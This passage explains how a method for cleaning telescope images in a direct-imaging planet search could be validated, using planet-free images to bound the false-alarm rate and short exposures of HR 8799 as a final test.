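They would also need many images without planets to measure the false-alarm rate. If 100 such images produced no false planets, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per image, at 95% confidence. In a survey of 165 stars, that could mean about five false planets. A final test could clean a few short exposures of HR 8799, chosen so that its known planets were close to the detection limit, and compare the results with longer observations.
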